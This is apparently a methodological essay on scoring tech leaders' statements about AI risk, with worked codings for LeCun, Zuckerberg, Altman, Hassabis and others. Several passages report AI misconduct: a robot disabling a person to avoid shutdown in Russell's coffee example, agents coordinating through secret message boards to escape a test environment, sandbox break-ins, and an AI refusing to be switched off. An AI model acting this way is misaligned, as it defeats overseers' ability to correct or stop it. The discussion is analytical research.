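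Judging positions has a weakness too, because a speaker's reputation can influence the score. Coders may give the same bland sentence about safety a 2 if Amodei said it and a 1 if Zuckerberg did. They should score the words in the passage, ideally with the speaker's name removed.

### What a probability of doom records

Headlines about worried executives often rely on "p(doom)", researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Amodei's 25% and Musk's figure of up to 20% alongside an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, of a 10–20% chance of human extinction. Hinton's estimate is for a specific event, but the other two figures are harder to use, as their original wording shows.

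At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not say what going badly would involve, and journalists interpreted the figure differently. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* linked it to a mixture of existential risks, misuse and threats to society. A coder relying on this coverage could record the same statement as misalignment, job loss or several risks at once.

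Amodei had been more explicit on a podcast in October 2023. Lovely quotes him putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. He said this combined the risks of the model itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, AI causing conflict among them, and society failing to cope. If the chance that at least one of these causes a catastrophe is 25%, the chance for misalignment alone could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. The coder therefore records 10–25% for all the risks together and leaves the likelihood for each one blank, rather than dividing 25% by four to get about 6% for misalignment.

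Amodei's figures also do not form a trend. They appear to show growing fear when ordered by date, but he may have been estimating a different event each time. In July 2023 he told Fortune there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that this "will go wrong", and a technology can go wrong without endangering civilisation.

*Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Musk, speaking about AI at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, said there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". At the same summit he called AI "a significant existential threat", which supports a concern level of 2. Neither remark identifies a cause, so the coder records the 2 and the percentage as unassigned, outside Musk's profile.

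The event was clearer in an interview with Senator Ted Cruz, which The Singju Post, a transcript site, dates to 17 March 2025. Cruz asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. Since Musk accepted the wording of the question, the coder can record a 10–20% chance of extinction between 2030 and 2035. But killer robots could be acting on their own or obeying an army, so the figure counts towards misalignment only if the rest of the exchange shows that Musk meant robots acting on their own.

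Later retellings add confusion. Cruz repeated the figure on television in September 2026, and TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated the original conversation to January. 55KRC's *Verdict with Ted Cruz* (2026), a radio station's podcast page, listed the complete interview again on 2 January, which probably explains the mistake. A coder who trusted TMZ's date would push the horizon back to 2031–2036. Counting Cruz's anecdote as a new statement by Musk would be worse, because Musk had avoided repeating the number in July. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, reminded him of it, he said only that the risk was "not zero", and when she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The summary published with the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) nevertheless says he maintained the 10–20% chance. On 2 December he said there was always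 a chance that a natural disaster, a world war or AI could bring humanity close to extinction. *Маск* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, gives no figure with the remark.

A probability is much easier to code when the leader specifies the event. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were above 10%. Axios reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The coder can enter both statements under misalignment, with a horizon of 2036.

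A coder records any probability a speaker gives with the speaker's own description of the event, and assigns it to a risk only if the speaker also names the cause or accepts a question that includes it. Remarks without numbers need the same care. In a 2023 television interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. The correspondent's voice-over then narrowed this to control over disinformation and fake images. The coder should use Pichai's own words, which are about misalignment.

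### Conditions, old statements and changed minds

Almost every warning about future AI is conditional, so a condition should not lower the concern score unless the speaker treats it as far-fetched. Someone who says "If one lab gets there first, it will run the world" is describing power concentration by a company. The coder scores the concern as usual, notes the condition, and leaves the likelihood blank unless the speaker says how likely one lab is to get there first.

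Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. This is a strong forecast, but a conditional one, and leaving out the condition would make it look like a prediction that humanity is doomed. Schmidt's remark that being first to highly capable AI would bring "a very, very profound advantage" gets no score for power concentration, because it describes an advantage rather than lasting control.

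Reassurances can also carry conditions, and a small transcription error can reverse their meaning. In December 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked Altman about AI taking over. In Lovely's transcript, he says society can cope as long as the playing field is fairly level and a single person or company "has vastly more power than anybody else". Those conditions contradict each other, so Altman probably said or meant "no one person", which would make his optimism depend on power staying spread out. A coder should check the recording before scoring the remark.

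Old statements stay in the file with their dates. Two years is a sensible limit for a current profile, though any limit is partly arbitrary. If a leader has said nothing about a risk in the last two years, the current score is blank, and the older score appears beside it with its year. Bezos's 0 for misalignment dates from 2018 and is evidence only of his view then. In December 2023 he said AI tools were much more likely to save us than to destroy us, but he didn't say how they might destroy us, so the remark isn't grounds for updating his misalignment score.

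A coder records a change of mind only when a leader returns to the same risk and describes it differently. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. That June he said he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) "showing up". His earlier score stands because the second remark is about the technology arriving, not about it escaping control.

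A leader who stops talking about a risk hasn't necessarily changed their mind about it. In November 2024 Amodei declined to give a p(doom) and talked about measuring risks without slowing economic progress. Lovely was right to see a change in his public emphasis, but ten months later Amodei gave an estimate of 25%. The same applies to Altman, who talks less about extinction than he once did.

Since the scores record stated concern and not private belief, a coder doesn't need to know whether a speaker is sincere. In a book that Lovely excerpts, the journalist Cade Metz describes a dinner at which Musk warned Zuckerberg and his researchers about AI, and nobody could tell whether he meant it or was posturing. His warning gets the same score either way. Lovely's report that Google co-founder Larry Page privately thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't much mind gets no score, because it rests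 on other people's accounts of private conversations.

### One exchange, coded field by field

Musk's July 2026 interview with The Economist has material for every field. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to run a world that contains people. He said there was still some risk from killer robots. He had decided to "look on the bright side" because he saw no way to stop the technology. He said he probably wouldn't press a stop button if one existed, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* and Fortune (2026) describe the remedy he proposed in the interview.

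| Field | Entry for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Concern level | 1 |
| Stated likelihood | Loss of control: likely, no number. Killer robots: "not zero". The 10–20% is the interviewer's, so the coder leaves it out |
| Stated severity | The end of humanity, in the interviewer's words, which Musk did not dispute |
| Time horizon | 2036 for loss of control; none for killer robots |
| Emphasis | Low. The interviewer raised killer robots both times, and Musk turned first to abundance and then to the end of the universe |
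| Proposed remedy | Leading labs, Chinese ones included, inspect each other's new models for a week or two before release and warn governments of any dangers |
| Date | 23 July 2026 (publication) |
| Venue | Interview with The Economist's editor-in-chief at a Tesla factory in Texas |
| Audience | The Economist's international readers and viewers, and probably investors, since this was his first long interview after SpaceX's stock-market listing |

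Misuse and power concentration stay blank. Musk did say that AI would eventually be in charge, but that belongs under misalignment, like Wang's "handover".

The concern level is the hardest entry to defend. A 2 is possible because Musk expects humans to lose control within ten years, which is not a remote event. But he expects that to end well and doesn't present it as a harm. The only harm he concedes is killer robots, which he mentions briefly and with no sign of urgency. Based on those statements, a 1 fits better, although he also says in the same interview that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. If he had said that in answer to the question about killer robots, the score would be 2.

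## Coding leaders who dismiss misalignment but fear concentrated control

Musk's entry came from a single interview. Leaders who have argued about AI for years have made many statements, and their scores can change from one to the next. LeCun, Zuckerberg and Arthur Mensch have all criticised the industry's talk of doom while warning that a few companies or governments could end up controlling AI. Mensch runs Mistral AI, a French company known for publishing model weights. On a single scale of worry, all three would probably rank near the bottom. Separate scores for each risk show that they differ even on misalignment, where Zuckerberg's latest statement scores 2 and LeCun's scores 0.

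### LeCun from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the code for each of LeCun's main statements and the strongest alternative a careful coder might defend.

| Date | What LeCun said | Code | Strongest rival code |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The idea that AI gravely threatens humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" | Misalignment 0 | Misalignment 1 |
| 2023 (post) | Regulating open AI would leave a few American and Chinese companies in control | Power concentration: company, 3 | No risk code, as a worry about market share |
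| 2024 | Worries about an existential threat are "complete B.S." | Misalignment 0 | Misalignment 1 |
| July 2025 | AI takeover is not the biggest danger, "at least in the short term" | Misalignment 1 | Misalignment 0 |
| July 2025 | The biggest danger is that everyone's information will come from a few companies' AI assistants | Power concentration: company, 3 | Other harm, as a worry about bias |
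| June 2026 | Blocking foreigners from Anthropic's models is like banning the printing press | Power concentration: rival state, 2 | No risk code, as a complaint about access |
| 1 October 2026 | He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity | Misalignment 0 | Unassigned, because extinction could have other causes |
| 12 October 2026 | AI taking over the world is science fiction | Misalignment 0 | Misalignment 1 |
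| 22 November 2026 | Amodei exaggerates the dangers so that he can "stay in control" | Power concentration: company, 2 | No risk code, as an attack on a competitor |

LeCun's June 2023 remark, made at a press event in Paris and covered by Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, is coded 0 because he ruled out a takeover altogether. He called the idea a projection of human nature onto machines, which would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He also said that if people realised a system was unsafe, they just wouldn't build it. He conceded that machines would one day outsmart people, though not for many years. A coder might take this as acknowledging a remote risk, but his timeline was only for the arrival of smarter machines.

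His score for power concentration stays at 3 because he feared for democracy and cultural diversity, according to The Decoder, though a coder could read his 2023 post on regulation as a worry about the market share of open models.

Searching for a leader's famous phrases can mislead a coder. In 2024, LeCun used "complete B.S." to describe the existential threat from AI. He used the phrase again in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), this time about the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. The second remark gets no score for misalignment.

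The July 2025 conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), is the hardest to code. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked LeCun why he was confident that AI would not act against its makers. LeCun described future systems that can only pursue a given objective within guardrails. He then admitted that designing those objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible. He put the chance that an AI system endangers at least some people at about the chance that your next flight will blow up. He acknowledged the risk but considered it remote, so the code is 1. A coder who takes the flight comparison to mean "never" would enter 0.

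Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also has to pass tests, and that chatbots don't because they can do so little harm.

Coders should work from the transcript of that session rather than the summary above it. The summary quotes LeCun on the biggest danger but leaves out his words "at least in the short term", which are part of the case for a 1. The transcript has errors too, such as printing the start of LeCun's answer on safety under Thompson's name.

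LeCun has sounded firmer in 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers a press event in Seoul where he opposed calls to slow AI down. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, which leaves open what later systems might do. But he also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule over people. Because this claim also covers future systems, his misalignment code is 0. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but he didn't say who would ask for them or why, so his misuse score stays blank.

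LeCun's June 2026 remark at a Paris trade fair shows how the holder codes depend on a speaker's job. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he described the American limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models as a medieval practice that keeps people stupid. His company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris, so the American government is coded as a rival state. Had he said the same thing a year earlier, while working for Meta, it would have been coded as his own state.

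In November LeCun similarly compared Amodei to Ottoman rulers who banned Arabic printing to keep control of dogma, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). His post is mostly an attack on a competitor, and a stricter coder would leave it out. It gets a 2 because LeCun describes one man deciding what everyone else may use.

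### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun's zeros rest on an argument he has made since at least 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in an article that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do". In their view, humans want power because evolution made them social animals that compete for rank, and nobody has to build that drive into a machine. LeCun pointed to orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't try to dominate one another.

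The main reply is that a machine can become dangerous without such a drive. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you stay switched on and have more resources, so systems with very different goals may all resist shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated it with a coffee-fetching robot in an online exchange with LeCun and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

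Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby has some probability *p* of switching it off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it ignores the person and 1 if it presses a button that disables them. Pressing the button is the better choice for any *p* above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and he compared such a machine to a car without brakes. In the example, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for disabling the person. The robot then gets 1 − *c* for pressing the button, so it presses only if *p* is greater than *c*, and never if *c* is 1 or more. LeCun also argued that engineers could add penalties as problems came up, that physical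 attack could destroy any machine, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing power.

Russell's side doubted that anyone could list every safeguard in advance, and Zador unintentionally illustrated the difficulty. He suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for harming people would not prevent a robot from shielding its switch in this way.

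LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer trained its systems to maximise clicks. Russell replied that a company had therefore given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun thought only fools would do. LeCun accepted that there would be mistakes, as with early jetliners, but not that they would threaten humanity's existence.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute was essentially about whether people can fix the gap between what they want and what a machine pursues. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not when the stakes were existential. Bengio has since moved further from LeCun. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their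 own could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years.

LeCun's explanation of the 2026 break-ins makes his older argument harder to defend. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, some of the best-funded developers did omit basic safeguards. He can still argue that such failures are preventable and that today's systems are too limited to cause a catastrophe. But his confidence then depends on labs getting better at security before their systems get much more capable.

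None of this changes LeCun's score, because a coder records how worried he says he is, not whether he should be. It belongs in the notes, though, because he might revise his dismissal if he lost faith in the engineers. The same exchange may also show where his fear of concentrated control comes from. He described laws as humanity's way of aligning companies and governments with the common good, and called the occasional failure of those laws a far more immediate existential threat than AI.

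### Mensch on extreme risks and elections

On 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the newspaper Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about Altman's and Amodei's warnings. Le Monde's article, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes him calling them mostly "distraction tactics". He said the real near-term risk was massive influence over how people think and vote, and that the people who talk about extreme risks owned the tools for it. He had already warned of an "information oligopoly" of assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

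Mensch scores 0 for misalignment because he called the extreme risks science fiction and the speeches about them deliberate diversions. The strongest alternative is a score of 1, because he said the risks are "still" science fiction, which could mean that they may become real later, and he limited his own ranking to the near future. But a single adverb is weak evidence for a higher score, especially in translation, so the coder should check it against the French recording.

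Mensch scores 3 for power concentration, with companies as the holder, but misuse is also a reasonable code. Le Monde mentions his fear of attempts to manipulate elections, and tilting a single election counts as misuse. But Mensch describes something that would last longer. If a few companies shape how people think, voters may never want to remove anyone, and his phrase "thought control instruments" suggests he has this in mind. A coder who finds this reading too generous would enter misuse 3.

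It is unclear whether Mensch also dismissed the risk of bioweapons. Le Monde asked him about warnings that included Amodei's essay, which covers biological weapons as well as AI systems out of control. But the article describes the extreme risks as scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, and he doesn't mention weapons in the remarks it quotes. His misuse score therefore stays blank. It becomes 0 if the recording shows that the interviewer asked about bioweapons.

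In 2024 Mensch called the industry's fascination with AI that surpasses humans "very religious", as Fortune (2024) reported. This remark gets no risk score because he was doubting a forecast about capability. In 2025 he said the greatest danger was that people would become lazy, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*. The coder enters this as a 3 under other harm. It doesn't contradict his 3 for power concentration in 2026, because each score ranks dangers within one statement, but a reader may wonder how settled his ranking is.

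### Zuckerberg in 2024 and 2026

Zuckerberg's position changed between his two longest statements on AI risk, so a single label would hide the change. The first is an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the second is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay he published on 10 August 2026.

| Risk | April 2024 interview | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1 (rival: 0) | 2 (rival: 1) |
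| Misuse | 2 (rival: 3) | 2 (rival: 1) |
| Power concentration | 2, rival state and company (rival: misuse only) | 3, companies and governments (rival: 2) |

In the interview, Zuckerberg said he worried less about an AI system doing something bad than about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government or a company. Patel asked if he meant that such an actor could overthrow the American government. "Or just cause a lot of mayhem", Zuckerberg answered. The reply covers both overthrow, which is power concentration, and mayhem, which is misuse, so the coder enters both. A stricter coder would enter only misuse, because Patel raised the overthrow and Zuckerberg immediately moved on from it.

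Both get a 2. Zuckerberg thought it made sense to worry about bioweapons, but he had no good answer when Patel asked how open models would stop one. He ranked the untrustworthy actor above misbehaving AI, but qualified this with "potentially". He also said his company had to spend much of its time on everyday harms such as fraud and incitement to violence.

The coder gives misalignment a 1. Zuckerberg put existential dangers among the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said he didn't think "the runaway case" of AI rapidly improving itself was particularly likely. Patel also asked what he would do if a model lied to its developers. Zuckerberg said the deception he worried about most was people using AI to generate misinformation. The coder files this answer under misuse, although the question was about misalignment.

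#### Whether the essay earns a 1 or a 2 for misalignment

A reader who skims the essay could easily enter a 1. Zuckerberg complains that many AI developers talk about little but doom, and he warns that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him, in an interview before publication, as more worried about centralization than "any of the specific risks others are talking about". Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* concludes that Zuckerberg sees the danger as someone else monopolising AI, rather than losing control of it.

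That conclusion goes too far. Roughly 800 words near the end of the essay deal with AI escaping human control. Zuckerberg calls this "the ultimate question of balance of power" and writes that at worst it "puts humanity in peril". In his account, once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't let its system direct a good deal of computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. A system given that computing power might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined.

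These passages support a 2. Zuckerberg describes the harm as grave and explains how it could happen. In 2024 he had called the runaway case unlikely, so the coder also records a change of mind. The best case for a 1 is that he seems to think the problem will more or less solve itself. He writes that letting an AI system direct its own goals isn't inherently harmful while people hold most of the power, and the only specific precaution he proposes is for labs to watch such systems and adjust if they see harmful behavior. But these are remedies, and a weak remedy doesn't lower the concern level, just as Amodei's tougher one didn't raise his. A 3 would be wrong because Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralization.

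#### One fear inside another

Zuckerberg partly treats misalignment as a form of power concentration. In one sentence he warns against superintelligence in the hands of a few "individuals, businesses, governments, or AI itself". Under the two-question rule, a coder records the human holders as power concentration and the AI as misalignment. Coding the whole sentence only as power concentration would miss his most serious statement about losing control.

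The code for his passage on secretive labs is misalignment, because the harm he describes is a machine out of control, although the passage sounds like a fear of companies. He writes that the most dangerous scenario for losing control would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", since nothing could then check the resulting superintelligence.

Zuckerberg treats rogue AI and concentrated power as one fear, so he can propose one remedy for both, giving everybody superintelligence. He imagines one person winning cases unfairly with a superintelligent lawyer, and then a world where everyone has such a lawyer. The idea is reasonable for rival people and companies but less convincing for rogue AI, because it assumes that AI systems will compete with each other and stay answerable to their owners. Platformer describes OpenAI's agents setting up secret message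 boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, then rebuilding the boards after the company deleted them. These agents cooperated, whereas Zuckerberg's remedy depends on AI systems competing, but they all came from one lab, so they are weak evidence about how systems from competing labs would behave.

Zuckerberg's own figures are also a problem for his plan. In his example, a self-improving system runs on 1% of the world's computing power and becomes 100 times as efficient as everything else. It then has 100 units of effective intelligence against 99 for the rest of the world. For people to direct 80% of all intelligence, the system could run on no more than about 0.25% of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg wants companies to commit the "significant majority" of their capacity to people's own goals, but in this example even 99% would not be enough. The plan works only if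 everyone else's systems quickly get the same efficiency gains, and he doesn't explain how they would.

He also argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust, so if billions of people use personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. Russell's Facebook example is a good answer. Billions of people used Facebook while it was optimizing for what even the company came to see as the wrong objective, so their use of it didn't prove that the objective was right.

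#### Bioterrorism and other risks in the essay

Zuckerberg lists bioterrorism among the important concerns and calls for "additional humility", because there is little history for judging how likely it is. But he adds that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has "rarely become a significant issue". He would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. In the meantime he wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new cures. Taken alone, this passage supports a 1 for misuse. He treats cyberattacks more urgently and wants leading labs to commit significant technical resources to protecting critical infrastructure, which brings the essay's misuse score to 2. The coder should note the difference, because the 2 would mislead a reader interested only in bioweapons.

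Platformer's columnist makes a stronger objection to the plan than to the score. Waiting for harmful cases makes sense when the first ones are small, but the first could be an engineered pandemic.

In the essay, Zuckerberg fears several possible holders of concentrated power. One is labs that keep their best models to themselves. Another is the state, because he fears that an imbalance between it and its citizens could end in a "totalitarian state". The codebook's rule counts that state as his own government. He also wants to slow geopolitical rivals because he thinks the leading countries will decide how far democratic values spread. A coder can enter this last fear as rival state, 2, though Zuckerberg says more about American leadership than about what a rival would do with the power.

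### Whose business each fear suits

When LeCun, Mensch and Zuckerberg warned about concentrated control, each worked for a company known partly for publishing its models, so a sceptic can say that the fear is a sales pitch. Zuckerberg himself gave commercial reasons for publishing in the 2024 interview. He said Meta would save billions of dollars if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. He also resented Apple and Google for deciding which features Meta could launch on phones, and didn't want the owners of closed AI models to have the same control over Meta. He said he would publish a model that cost $10 billion "as long as it's helping us".

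The 2026 essay fits Meta's interests even more closely. Platformer's columnist matches its proposals to Meta's need for faster approval for data centres, export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, looser rules on training data, and legal protection for learning from other companies' models. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg about open source but says that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

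Critics make the opposite charge just as often, saying that fear of extinction suits companies that already lead, because strict rules are cheaper for them than for newcomers and rules against open models would remove their free competitors. LeCun accused Altman and Hassabis of this in 2023. Mensch has said that American companies use "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, to protect their monopolies, according to PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco firms of the 1950s. He argues that tobacco executives answered unwelcome evidence by calling for more research, while AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers.

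Critics of the doom talk don't all agree about whom it helps. LeCun told Forlini that it was bad for the AI industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". It could still help one leading company while hurting the industry, but then it isn't simply advertising. Some of the fear also looks sincere. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at several labs have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. But their distress doesn't prove that their chief executives mean what they say.

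A coder should not lower a leader's score just because the fear suits his business. That would mean guessing at private belief, and the coder would have to do it to nearly everyone, Amodei included. A match between fear and business is also weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere people choose employers who share their views. The Decoder makes this point about LeCun, who could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. He has said that he argued inside the company for publishing its Llama models.

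A better solution is to add a field to the record for whether the speaker's company would gain from the remedy he proposes. Coders should fill it in for every leader and give the reason. For Zuckerberg's essay, the entry is "yes: looser data rules and open models help Meta". For a statement against the speaker's own interests, the entry is "no", and readers can give it more weight. Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models is a modest example because it limits his own authority, though he still controls the company.

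Coders can also check whether a leader's stated fears persist after a change of job or strategy. LeCun kept warning about concentrated control after he left Meta, which suggests he wasn't only speaking for his employer. But he still has a commercial interest in the debate. According to Brown University, his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models, so it gains if investors believe that those models are a dead end and, by extension, less dangerous than their makers claim.

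Zuckerberg proposed a similar test for his competitors in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he doubted that companies which had started publishing models only under pressure from Meta would continue without it. Researchers can apply the test to him too. In the essay he promises that Meta will "resume" releasing open models, so there was a gap in releases. If he kept warning about concentration during that gap, his fear probably isn't just a justification for Meta's product strategy.

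A clear commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. In November, LeCun attacked Amodei in reply to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use the model or take it back. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a ban on open models. It would clearly profit from one, but Amodei's statement about the weights is true regardless.

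## Coding leaders who put misuse first or fear several risks at once

LeCun, Mensch and Zuckerberg each named concentrated control as their main worry in at least one major statement. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are harder to code. All but Musk call several risks serious in the same text, so most of their scores are 2s. The coder has to note any ranking they give, and check whether they mention a danger first because they think it is the worst or only because they expect it soonest.

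### Hassabis on attacks and loss of control

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, a few weeks before he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, so the coder records his views under that job. He discusses the dangers in the order he expects them to arrive. He writes that the strongest models already cause problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge". He places the need to keep control of systems that improve themselves and act more and more on their own further off, "on the horizon".

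The cyber, biological and nuclear threats get a 2 for misuse, although the essay never mentions an attacker. "Bio risks" could mean a terrorist with a chatbot or an AI system acting alone, and a strict coder would leave the passage unassigned. The meaning is clearer in an interview published alongside the essay, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis calls today's cyber risks "warning shots" and says that within 18 months far graver biological and nuclear threats could be inside open-source models beyond any government's control. A danger that grows when anybody can download the model comes mainly from people. A coder who searched for "control" would wrongly file this remark under misalignment.

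Misalignment also gets a 2. Hassabis wants testers to check whether AI agents try to get around their safety limits or show signs of deception, and he wants models to reason in text that people can read. He would also let a new American standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. He thinks artificial general intelligence is "probably only a few short years away", so "on the horizon" means soon here. The strongest alternative is a 1, which would fit if the phrase meant remote.

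He expects misuse to come first, but he never says it is worse, and he doesn't clearly emphasize it more. The essay has one sentence on cyber, nuclear and biological threats and one on control, then one on testing for dangerous capabilities and one on testing agents for deception. He talks more about weapons in the interview, but Axios chose which remarks to print. A coder who gave misuse a 3 would be treating the soonest danger as the main one.

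His score for power concentration is blank because he doesn't warn that anyone will gain control over others. He writes that society, and not technologists alone, should settle what values people live by and how the economy works after AI. A generous coder might enter a 1 for that. He gets the side code for racing because he says an intense commercial and geopolitical race is pushing the technology ahead of people's understanding of it.

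The entry for whether his company would gain from the remedy is "partly". According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams for a certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. He would exempt less capable models from the tests, which would spare most small companies, but not one that publishes a frontier model.

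### Altman from 2015 to 2026

The table codes Altman's main statements. His main worry appears to move from machines to attackers, and then to concentrated power.

| Date | What Altman said | Code | Strongest rival code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | Misalignment 3 | Unassigned, if the coder reads only that sentence |
| May 2023 | If AI "goes wrong, it could go quite wrong" | 2, unassigned | Misalignment 2 |
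| June 2025 | Solve alignment first, then keep superintelligence from becoming too concentrated | Misalignment 2; power concentration 1 | Power concentration blank, as he describes no harm |
| July 2025 | A "bad guy" with superintelligence worries him more than loss of control | Misuse 3; misalignment 2 | Misuse 2 |
| February 2026 | AI should be democratised, not left under concentrated control | Power concentration: holder unnamed, 2 | Power concentration 1 |
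| 4 June 2026 | Congress should require checks on orders for synthetic DNA (a letter he signed) | Misuse 2 | Misuse 1 |
| 8 June 2026 | A few companies, governments or individuals must not hold the power | Power concentration 2; misalignment 2 | Power concentration 3 |
| August 2026 | A handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI | Power concentration: company, 2 | Power concentration 3 |

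The 2015 statement is from a blog post in which Altman thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike than machine intelligence, but less likely to kill everyone. In his warning to the Senate, recalled in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*, he didn't say what would cause the harm. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement written by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but also named no cause. A coder should leave the Senate warning and the 2023 statement unassigned, even though journalists have usually treated them as warnings about rogue machines.

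Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" shows why coders need to read the original text. Near the end, he says that developers must solve alignment, and that the world should then avoid leaving superintelligence too concentrated with any person, company or country. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the essay's central idea as AI being all upside. That fairly describes the tone, but a coder relying on it would score the essay 0 for every risk.

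#### Three scenarios at the Federal Reserve

When Altman spoke to bankers and regulators at the Federal Reserve in July 2025, an audience member asked what kept him up at night. He described three scenarios, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). In the first, an adversary of the United States gets superintelligence before others can defend themselves and uses it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or steal everyone's money. In the second, an AI refuses to let people switch it off. In the third, models "accidentally take over the world" because people come to rely on systems they cannot understand.

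Altman's adversary scenario is misuse because he describes sabotage and theft. A coder might consider power concentration because the attacker could be a hostile state, but Altman doesn't describe the attacker gaining lasting rule.

An AI refusing to be switched off is misalignment. He says this is "less of a concern to me than the first category", though it would be very grave if it happened. This comparison supports coding misuse as 3 and misalignment as 2.

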